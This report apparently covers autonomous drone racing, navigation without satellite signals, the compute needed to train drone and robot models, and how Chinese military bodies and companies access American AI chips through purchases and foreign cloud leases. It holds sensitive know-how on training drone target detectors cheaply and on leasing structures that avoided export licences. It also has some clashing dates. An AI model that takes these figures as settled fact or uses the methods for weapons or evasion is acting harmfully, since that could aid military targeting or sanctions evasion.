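The fast policies were less reliable. The one that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights, while a slower one completed 88 per cent of its 43. The winning policy crashed twice, both times because hard turns pushed the accelerometer beyond its range and corrupted the position estimate. After the team replaced the bad readings with predictions from a model of the drone, all three remaining flights succeeded.

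Bahnam and colleagues do not report the training hardware or time. One workstation would probably be enough, since the policy is half the size of Swift's and the method closely follows that of Ferede and colleagues. 张 (2026) reports in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* that *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026.

At the league's next championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat the autonomous drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five races to four. Fast Company Middle East reports that the score was level before the last race, in which the drone hit a gate. TII had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of Delft's 12.832, according to Bernama. Speed was no longer the obvious weakness, but one mistake could still end a race. Dajani (2026) writes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale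 in Abu Dhabi*, on the institute's own site, that few people in the hall had expected the human to win.

Delft won the main race between several autonomous drones. In 2025 it came third in that event after flying into a slower competitor that its software could not detect. The head of the organising body attributes the higher speeds and better stability since the first season almost entirely to software (DroneLife, 2026).

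The teams divided the work between learned and conventional software in different ways. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a TII system that computed the fastest path in advance and used a conventional controller to follow it. In tests, a professional pilot's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the drone's took 5.60. SkyDreamer, a later Delft system, uses neural networks for almost the whole job.

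| System | Finding the gates | Estimating position | Choosing the path | Controlling the motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Learned | Conventional, with learned gate detection | Learned | Conventional |
| TII's system | Learned | Conventional, with learned gate detection | Conventional | Conventional |
| MonoRace | Learned | Conventional, with learned gate detection | Learned | Learned |
| SkyDreamer | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |

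Defence companies are interested in these skills. In 2026 the American weapons maker Anduril launched the AI Grand Prix, where teams fly the same model of drone and only the software differs. Semafor reports a top prize of $500,000 and a job at the company, although a winner from China could not take the job. About 3,000 teams entered, according to Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. Fifteen reached the semi-final in California, where nobody knew the gates' exact positions beforehand. A Kazakh team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it cautiously. That was enough for ninth place and a spot in the ten-team final in Ohio.

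The Abu Dhabi league also races driverless cars, which can carry much more equipment. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) lists seven cameras, four radars, three laser scanners and a workstation graphics card on each car. In 2024 the best autonomous car was 10 seconds a lap slower than the former Formula 1 driver Daniil Kvyat. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to a few seconds by September 2026.

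### Navigation without satellite signals

Most drones get their position from satellite systems such as the American GPS. The signals are weak, so buildings can block them and jammers can drown them out. A drone that loses the signals has to work out its position from its own sensors.

Inertial sensors alone are accurate only briefly. The software adds up the measured accelerations to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance, so a small constant error grows with the square of the time:

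position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

An acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared, about half a per cent of gravity, puts the position estimate off by 90 metres after one minute.

Visual-inertial odometry reduces this drift by also following points in the camera images. If a stone moves across the picture, the software can work out how the camera moved. Small errors still add up, and the software loses track of the points when fast motion blurs the image. The method measures only movement from the starting point, so the drone needs landmarks in known places to correct its position.

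In racing, the gates serve as landmarks. MonoRace's software finds a gate's corners in the image and calculates where the camera must be for the gate to look that way. In simulation, the typical error was 10 centimetres when the software allowed for the delay in processing each image, and 29 centimetres when it did not. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another entry for the Abu Dhabi race that combined odometry with corrections based on the gates.

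The method depends on good images and an accurate map of the track. Position estimates from a single gate became unreliable beyond about 5 metres. On one flight, electrical interference spoiled 75 per cent of the images. The drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate, but hit the next. On another flight, it completed the course with half the images damaged.

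Outdoors, a drone can compare its camera images with a map made from aerial or satellite photographs. The software uses the drone's rough position to select part of the map, adjusts for height and viewing angle, and looks for patterns that appear in both pictures, such as road junctions or field boundaries. When several matches agree, they give the drone's position, which a Kalman filter combines with the odometry.

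The map is small enough to carry on a memory card. An area of 100 by 100 kilometres at half a metre per pixel contains 40 billion pixels, or 120 gigabytes in uncompressed colour, which ordinary image compression could reduce to around 12 gigabytes. To train a matching program, developers need pairs of pictures of the same place in different seasons and light. Fine-tuning the program should take about as much computing as fine-tuning an object detector, since both process ordinary images with fairly small networks.

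NASA used map matching to land its Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The agency designed the system to reduce a position error of about 3 kilometres to about 40 metres, using a map made from orbit. Unlike Mars, Earth has trees, snowploughs and new buildings that can make a map out of date. Snow, darkness, fog and smoke can also hide the mapped features, and open water and sand may have no lasting features to map.

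Perseverance's small helicopter, Ingenuity, showed how a lack of visible features can cause a crash. It had no satellite positioning and tracked its movement with a downward-facing camera. In January 2024 it flew over smooth sand ripples that had few features for the camera to track. NASA's investigators concluded that poor navigation data probably led to a hard landing that broke its rotor blades.

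### World models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given recent observations and an action. Once the model is trained, developers can use it as a simulator to train a policy, rather than writing a simulator by hand.

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) applied this to racing. A separate network marks the gates in each camera image. The world model works out the drone's position and condition from a sequence of these marked images, and the policy uses the world model's internal state to control the motors. In real flights the drone reached 21 metres per second. The system also adapted to a tilted camera or a weakening battery, so the team did not have to measure the camera angle after every crash.

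Training took 17 million steps and about 50 hours on a 40-gigabyte partition of one A100.

17,000,000 steps / 180,000 seconds ≈ 94 steps per second

Swift's workstation ran about 350 times as many steps per second. The comparison is rough because the chips and step lengths may differ, but processing pictures and training a world model clearly takes much more computation than giving a small policy a list of positions. Even so, 50 hours on a whole A100 would cost only about €56 at the hourly rate of the Hungarian supercomputer Komondor.

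Models meant for many places and situations need far more computing power. In 2023 the British driving company Wayve described GAIA-1, a world model that generates video of road scenes and can show how they would change if the car steered differently. Wayve trained GAIA-1's central network, which has 6.5 billion weights, for 15 days on 64 A100 GPUs, using 4,700 hours of driving recorded in London.

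NVIDIA's Cosmos models, released in January 2025, generate video for training robots and vehicles in general. NVIDIA started with 20 million hours of raw video and used a cluster of 10,000 H100s over three months. If every chip ran the whole time, the total was about 22 million chip-hours, nearly a thousand times GAIA-1's. That total covers a family of models, so a single model needed less.

### Vision-language-action models

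A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. The same approach could let someone tell an inspection drone to check the third pylon for rust.

OpenVLA, published by American university and industry researchers in 2024, has 7 billion weights. Training it on 970,000 recorded robot tasks took 14 days on 64 A100s. In 2025 NVIDIA reported that training GR00T N1, a 2-billion-weight model for humanoid robots, took about 50,000 H100-hours. A single training run on the cluster used could take up to 1,024 chips.

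| System | What it does | Training hardware | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Flies a known track | One RTX 3090 | 50 minutes | 0.8 |
| SkyDreamer | Flies a known track from camera images | Part of one A100 | 50 hours | Up to 50 |
| OpenVLA | Turns instructions into robot movements | 64 A100s | 14 days | 21,500 |
| GAIA-1, central network | Predicts road scenes | 64 A100s | 15 days | 23,000 |
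| GR00T N1 | Controls humanoid robots | Up to 1,024 H100s | About two days if all ran at once | 50,000 |
| Cosmos, whole family | Generates video for training robots | 10,000 H100s | Three months | Up to 22 million |

The chips differ in speed, so the last column gives only a rough comparison. It also leaves out failed experiments and, for the two robot models, the training of the base models they were built on.

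These systems are too large for a small drone to run in flight. OpenVLA produces about six commands a second on a large gaming graphics card, while MonoRace's policy sends 500 a second from a microcontroller. Verraest and colleagues also consider world models with a billion weights impractical on drones. A large model could still choose a destination a few times a minute while a small policy flies the drone, or it could run in a data centre and train a smaller model.

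As with vision models, later users can avoid most of the training computation by starting from published weights, which are available for OpenVLA, GR00T N1 and Cosmos. OpenVLA reports adapting its model to a new task in 10 to 15 hours on a single A100 by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

### From one workstation to thousands of chips

Training a policy to race on a known track, keep a drone stable in gusts or follow a planned path needs only one workstation, provided the policy receives positions rather than images. Training from images in a simple simulated scene may take one data-centre chip a few days. An organisation can buy that equipment in an ordinary shop or rent it for less than the price of a drone, so limits on large clusters matter as little here as for small detectors.

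Tens of chips become useful for training a driving model on thousands of hours of video, or a robot model on hundreds of thousands of recorded tasks. They also help when training many variations of a small policy. The Delft team flew six policies at the 2025 race, each trained with its own reward settings or range of randomized physics. These training runs don't have to exchange data, so a developer can spread them over separate cheap machines without the fast network of a cluster.

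Building general world models from scratch takes thousands of chips, and training the largest vision-language-action models quickly may too. Of the systems in the table, only GR00T N1 and Cosmos used clusters above the American threshold of about 758 H100s.

For some developers, storage is a better reason to use a cloud than computing power. Suppose a mapping company runs 50 survey cars, each with seven two-megapixel cameras taking 30 pictures a second. At one byte per pixel, one car produces about 1.5 terabytes an hour. If each car drives six hours a day, the fleet records about 450 terabytes a day, or 23 terabytes after compression by a factor of 20. A one-gigabit connection carries less than 11 terabytes a day, so the company would need a faster line or have to send disks to the data centre.

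After a year of 250 working days, the archive would hold nearly 6,000 terabytes. Searching it for rare events, such as a child running into the road, requires reading large parts of it, and many engineers may need to do so at once. Moving it elsewhere would take months on most office connections, so the company will probably rent chips in the building where the data is stored. A team training a racing policy has no such archive because its simulator produces the flights as it runs. Swift's final tuning used less than a minute of recordings from the real aircraft.

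## Chinese military and research institutions as cloud customers

Much of what outsiders know about China's demand for rented AI chips comes from public procurement notices. State bodies, including many units of the Chinese military (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA), publish tenders describing the goods or services they want to buy. An award notice later names the winning supplier and usually the price, but neither document proves that the supplier delivered anything.

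In August 2024 Reuters published the first detailed account of cloud rentals in these notices. The article, republished by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, drew on more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and identified at least 11 state-linked entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as their cloud provider, but those that bought access went through Chinese intermediaries.

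Reuters also published a list of the buyers. These seven entries give the most detail (a dollar was worth about seven yuan):

| Buyer | What it sought | Yuan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 | Bought through Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Bought through Xiamen Hanwei, but AWS denies that it included restricted chips |
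| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its own language model | 184,000 | The lab says it dropped the purchase |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas AWS account for using Claude 3, a model from the American company Anthropic | 600,000 | Bought, according to the tender document |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on a server with eight A100s | 196,000 | Bought from Shenzhen Yunbing |
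| Tsinghua University | Ten or more servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Awarded to Beijing Parallel Technology |
| University of Science and Technology of China, Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Supplied through a Hefei company, cloud provider unknown |

Of the other four, Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge by) to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The carmaker Changan looked for a supplier of similar accounts. A coal research institute and the operator of China's largest academic database wanted access to A100s.

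The Southern University contract is specific enough to work out a price:

8 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 23,400 chip-hours

196,000 yuan / 23,400 ≈ 8.4 yuan, or about $1.17, per chip-hour

That is close to the official rate on Hungary's Komondor supercomputer. The same number of A100-hours would also have been enough to train the robot model OpenVLA.

At that price, the Fujian college's 85,000 yuan would have paid for about 10,000 chip-hours, or two and a half hours on a cluster of 4,000 chips. This makes plausible AWS's explanation that nearly all of the contract was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. The supplier may have described the largest cluster AWS offered.

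The Suzhou request was much larger, at 4,000 A100s. Each A100 has a total processing performance of about 5,000, so the total is about 20 million, well above the 12 million threshold in the American rule of November 2026. The institute did not specify a purpose. Two months after its tender, the US Commerce Department put the parent university on the Entity List, citing both quantum technology that could help China's military and the university's involvement in the country's nuclear programme.

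AWS said it complied with all applicable American laws, and Reuters noted that providing access to restricted chips through the cloud did not break those laws. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said its own services were not supported in China and that the Azure version operated under Microsoft's policies. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, although subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use it from supported countries. After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts saying that some services were not available in its Chinese regions, and removed several promotional posts.

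### Renting chips and using a hosted model

Seven of the 11 buyers wanted chips and three wanted to use a finished model. Zhejiang Lab wanted computing power for a model of its own. The difference matters for drones because a customer who rents chips ends up with model weights it can load onto an aircraft.

A hosted model stays on the provider's machines. The customer sends it text or images and gets answers back. If the provider closes the account, the customer loses access to the model but keeps the answers already received. The provider has more chance to notice misuse, because every request passes through its software. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a hosted model, though developers on the ground can use the model's answers to train a smaller one that the drone can carry.

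An organisation can also avoid the cloud by downloading a model's published weights and running it on its own computers, where no cloud provider can monitor its use or cut off access. Chinese companies have published the weights of many strong models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report found that the PLA had explored using Chinese models on isolated internal networks for software development and AI agents.

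### Military users who rent

The 2024 review did not identify a PLA unit among the customers. Later research found military rentals, but the best-documented one used chips inside China.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. One record shows that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a 20-million-yuan framework contract for chip time to Paratera, a commercial computing company. The military sends its computing jobs to the chips, which stay in a Chinese data centre. Paratera appears to be the same firm as Beijing Parallel Technology, which won Tsinghua's contract.

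At the Southern University's price, 20 million yuan would buy about 2.4 million A100-hours, enough to run 270 chips for a year. The actual amount may be smaller, because a framework contract usually sets terms for later orders. The logistics force also runs military hospitals, so the computing jobs may be unrelated to weapons.

In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* on the center's Emerging Technology Observatory site. The analysis draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA issued over three years. Most of the requests for computing hardware were for chips to install on the buyer's premises, but several were for cloud computing.

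In July 2024 one PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to running about 1,100 cores, the separate calculating units in an ordinary processor, for a year. The supplier also had to be able to provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick treat the request as an attempt to reach controlled hardware through an intermediary. The supplier could have met the chip requirement with only V100s, which are older and much slower than A100s.

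Universities with close military ties have also tried to rent computing power. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that have a history of defence work and are under American sanctions. In December 2025 its cybersecurity school issued a tender to rent computing power at the level of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, wanted to rent H200s.

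Bloomberg could not tell whether either university had obtained access or how they would use the chips. It found no evidence of export control violations or any sign that the universities wanted large numbers of chips. Many of the requests it reviewed were for a single server with eight chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said such a server was enough to adapt a leading open-weight Chinese model for military uses such as autonomous weapons development.

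The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), an article on the WireScreen study, adds that military-linked research institutes have increasingly rented chips from commercial data centres. An export-control rule on remote access to foreign data centres would not affect rentals inside China, which use chips already brought into the country before the restrictions, under a licence or by smuggling.

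### Military users who buy

There is much more evidence of buying. More than 540 of the WireScreen records name a specific AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 (a version made to comply with the first American restrictions) in 70, and the H100 in 58. Some of the requests date from before the restrictions, so these figures are not a count of illegal sales.

McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick could not estimate from the documents how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the notices required domestic technology.

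In July 2026 C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, published *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet on purchases by universities and research institutes. C4ADS analysts examined procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products often handled the deals.

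None of the four buyers described in the fact sheet mentioned drones. A state telecommunications institute contracted to buy four A100s for a communications platform. Peking University's purchase included controlled networking equipment for medical AI, and Minzu University of China bought a facial recognition server for classrooms. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS bases its military concerns on the buyers' institutional ties. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, has supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer.

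In a fuller report published in September, C4ADS (2026) describes most of the buyers as tied to the government and the defence industry. It warns that the count is almost certainly too low because it covers about six months and only the chips named in the documents. The number of chips that reached military projects could still be far below 56.

The evidence is weakest on delivery. According to The New York Times, the WireScreen records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not that the chips arrived. John Costello, who wrote the study, therefore overstated the case when he told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The Wire China reports, for example, that a company called Sitonholy won a bid in 2022 to supply processors to a cyber unit. The records do not show whether Sitonholy fulfilled the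 contract, although the Commerce Department later sanctioned it for acquiring American goods to support the PLA.

A case from autumn 2026 raises the same doubt. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) describes a notice of 21 October in which Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the would-be renters, chose a supplier for two H200 cards at 874,700 yuan. The notice did not confirm delivery or the cards' origin. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), apparently about the same case, treats the purchase as complete.

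In March 2026 Beihang announced that it had bought a workstation with four A100s, though Techzine notes that it is unclear how the university obtained it. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a national supercomputing centre has continued to buy Nvidia products. Such a centre can matter more than a laboratory because it serves many outside users.

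NVIDIA denies that the Chinese military depends on its products. The company told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on at least 100,000 chips, far more than the military had requested.

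This answer is fair for the largest language models but weak for drones, because drone detectors and racing policies need only a single chip. An organisation that wants only a small detector therefore has little need to buy or rent an H200, since a Chinese chip or an ordinary graphics card would do.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Bloomberg that China favoured cooperation on chips and opposed the "weaponisation of technological and economic issues". It did not address the individual tenders.

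### Drones and target recognition

In an October 2025 investigation, republished by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters examined the PLA's use of AI through hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters reported that two dozen of the tenders and patents described attempts to make drones recognise and track targets, or fly in formation, with little human help. In one patent filing, Beihang researchers used DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions about small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

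The reporters also found 35 patent applications from the previous two years that mentioned A100s, all filed by the Seven Sons or the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that mentioned Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

Another patent application describes work similar to the detector training covered earlier in this report. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied to patent a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images. The application stated that the inventors had trained the model on A100s, but did not say who owned the chips or when they had reached China. If the model was about the size of YOLO26s, a single A100 could have trained it from random weights in a day or two.

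Reuters could not determine whether the institutions had stockpiled their chips before the restrictions began, or whether anyone had built all the products in the documents. Companies and universities also patent ideas they never use. The Chinese defence ministry did not answer questions about military uses of AI. Rizzo said NVIDIA could not track individual resales of its products, and that small numbers of old chips enabled nothing new and raised no security concern.

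The PLA may also be moving away from American hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025. He told Reuters that the military had increased its use of contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defence Technology, said in 2024 that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

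### Small models trained on American outputs

At the end of July 2026 Reuters reported on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, after reviewing more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases. Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reproduces the story.

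Researchers at PLA Unit 96941 wanted software that could summarise program code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then trained a Chinese model on those summaries so that they could run it entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes their paper's finding that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

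Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier to monitor social media and moderate content. Cheung appears to have swapped the citations for three of his examples, including this one, which makes the original paper harder to trace.

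Reuters also described two studies on unmanned systems. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even without a communications link. In early 2026, China's Academy of Military Sciences published a study that used distillation to run target recognition on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

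Reuters does not identify an American teacher model in either of those studies. The confirmed uses of American models' outputs involve text and code, and the drone researchers may have used their own large vision models as teachers. GPT-3.5 could not have labelled aerial photographs, because it handled only text.

The evidence that researchers used American hosted models is nonetheless fairly strong, because they reported doing so in their own papers. But it is dated, since Cheung estimates that papers appear one to two years after the work, which means these describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. Newer hosted models can interpret images, and could help to label training data or serve as teacher models for training a vision model.

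Anthropic told Reuters that it did not provide commercial access to Claude in China or to firms that Beijing controls, and that it monitored for violations. Its policy was looser in 2024, when foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still use Claude. OpenAI, the PLA and China's foreign ministry did not respond. China has rejected American claims of improper distillation. It accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argues that American firms do similar things.

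### From a rented chip to a working drone

No public record connects rented foreign computing power to a drone in service with the Chinese military. The evidence for the separate steps varies in strength:

| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Military bodies buy American AI chips | Award notices, and buyers' own announcements | Strong for demand, moderate for delivery |
| Military bodies rent chips inside China | The logistics force's contract with Paratera | Moderate, since the use is unknown |
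| Chinese institutions rent chips from foreign providers | Shenzhen University's AWS account | Moderate for civil users, with no confirmed PLA unit |
| Military researchers use American hosted models | Their own published papers | Strong, but for text and code |
| AI runs on a working military unmanned vehicle | Norinco's P60 | Weak, resting mainly on official publicity |
| Rented foreign chips trained the software of a fielded drone | None | No public evidence |

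The state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60 vehicle in February 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, it uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. The P60 is therefore linked to American hardware through a published model rather than through hardware rented by Norinco or the PLA.

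Other records concern onboard hardware. According to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, the PLA sought a Jetson module for a 33-pound robot dog in a pilot project, a need that rented cloud computing could not have met.

The lack of a documented case involving a fielded drone is weak evidence that none exists. A small object-detection model costs so little to train that a researcher could pay with a bank card, without issuing a tender. Someone who recovered the drone could identify its onboard computer, as Ukrainian investigators have done with Russian weapons, but the model's weights would not normally show where it was trained. Proof would probably require the provider's records or an account from someone who worked on the project.

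The Chinese military could also benefit from rented foreign chips indirectly, through Chinese technology companies. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that Alibaba and ByteDance train large language models on American chips in third-country data centres. The PLA has asked for Alibaba's Qwen models, and for an unspecified DeepSeek model to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. However, no public document identifies a model that was trained abroad and that a PLA unit has used in an unmanned system.

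## Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres

Chinese technology companies rent AI chips abroad in far larger numbers than the universities in the procurement records do. Usually, a company outside China buys the chips, installs them in Malaysia, Indonesia or another nearby country, and leases most or all of them to one Chinese customer. The customer's engineers use the chips remotely, from China or an office in Singapore.

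Until November 2026 a Malaysian or Indonesian company could generally buy advanced American chips without a licence, unless it had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The region is also close to China, which keeps network delays short.

### Who owns, operates and uses the chips

Suppose a Singapore company buys 1,000 chips from an American supplier. It has no building of its own, so it pays a data-centre operator in Malaysia for a hall, electricity and cooling. It then leases all the chips for three years to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai software company.

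| Party | Role | Law that applied before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American supplier | Sells and ships the servers | The EAR, which made it check the destination, the buyer, the buyer's parent and the end use |
| Singapore owner | Owns the chips and leases them out | The EAR if it moved the chips or handed them to someone else, and Singapore law on customs declarations |
| Malaysian operator | Provides the building, power and cooling | Malaysian law, and the EAR if it helped to move the chips unlawfully |
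| Singapore subsidiary | Signs the lease and pays | The EAR if it took possession of the chips, but ordinarily not for using them remotely |
| Engineers in Shanghai | Run the training jobs | Mainly Chinese law, including limits on sending some data abroad |

Because its parent is in China, the subsidiary would have needed an American licence to buy the chips and install them in the same hall. Leasing them let its engineers run the same programs without anyone needing a licence. Large leases of this kind have required one since 19 November 2026.

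### INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent

The Wall Street Journal described one of these deals in November 2025. It reported that Aivres, a Californian server company part-owned by the blacklisted Chinese manufacturer Inspur, sold 32 racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for about $100 million. The buyer, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, put the racks in a Jakarta data centre for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use.

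32 racks × 72 chips = 2,304 chips

$100 million / 2,304 ≈ $43,000 per chip

Each of these chips has a total processing performance of roughly 40,000, so together they total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. INF Tech said that it complied with American export rules and did no military research, and that its interests were finance and scientific work such as drug discovery.

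In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing some 36,000 chips. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, had gained access to much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka, Japan, owned by the Japanese company Datasection.

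These accounts rely partly on unnamed sources, and the number of chips installed may differ from the number planned. But they show that the owners were buying chips for known Chinese customers, whose demand justified the purchase.

Moving training data abroad can be harder than renting the servers. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Together they carried 4,800 terabytes of data, which would have taken well over a year to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. They needed to carry only a few hundred gigabytes of results home.

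### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is better documented than any of these firms. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business, and took its present name in March 2023. By November 2023 it was an official NVIDIA cloud partner, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters explainer. Alice Huang, later its chief executive, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata.

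Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) relays a Bloomberg estimate, based on Malaysian and Indonesian trade records, that Megaspeed had acquired about $4.6 billion of NVIDIA equipment. That would buy about 107,000 chips at the price Indosat paid. The true number could be higher if some are older chips, which cost less, or lower if the equipment includes networking gear.

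Bloomberg found that Megaspeed rented much of this capacity to Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and company filings record a prepayment of up to $474 million that June. The agreement does not specify a purpose, but a source close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that it was for renting AI computing power.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for capacity in Southeast Asia. Nobody has published Megaspeed's share. The $4.2 billion may include the $474 million. Neither sum can be added to the $4.6 billion, because Megaspeed may have bought equipment with Alibaba's money.

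Apex also took security for its payments. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) cites corporate records in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex on 18 June 2024. The Financial Times described the pledge as covering Speedmatrix's entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

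The person who spoke to Reuters said that data-centre companies and their customers commonly arrange prepayments. Even so, a tenant that pays early enough to fund the hardware, and has a claim on the machines if the owner defaults, is partly in the position of a lender. Apex could not simply have collected the machines, however, because it has a Chinese parent and would have needed an American licence to take possession.

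Apex's parent company is not obvious from the company register. Liang reports that Apex belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by Alibaba Group Holding, which is also incorporated in the Caymans but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

### The investigations

The US has investigated Megaspeed for more than two years without publicly accusing it of a specific offence. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), issued in mid-November, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

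In June 2025 NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company to check how it was using its chips and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither BIS nor the Justice Department disclosed what the visit had found or why NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) notes that they also announced no charges and gave no number or value for the chips in question.

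In October 2025, NVIDIA told The New York Times that it had looked into the matter and had no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. That is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop sales to the customer four months earlier, unless the halt was only a precaution.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed under its own laws since February 2025 to determine whether anyone made false declarations when buying servers. Six people linked to the company remain under investigation. Some of the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis for prosecution.

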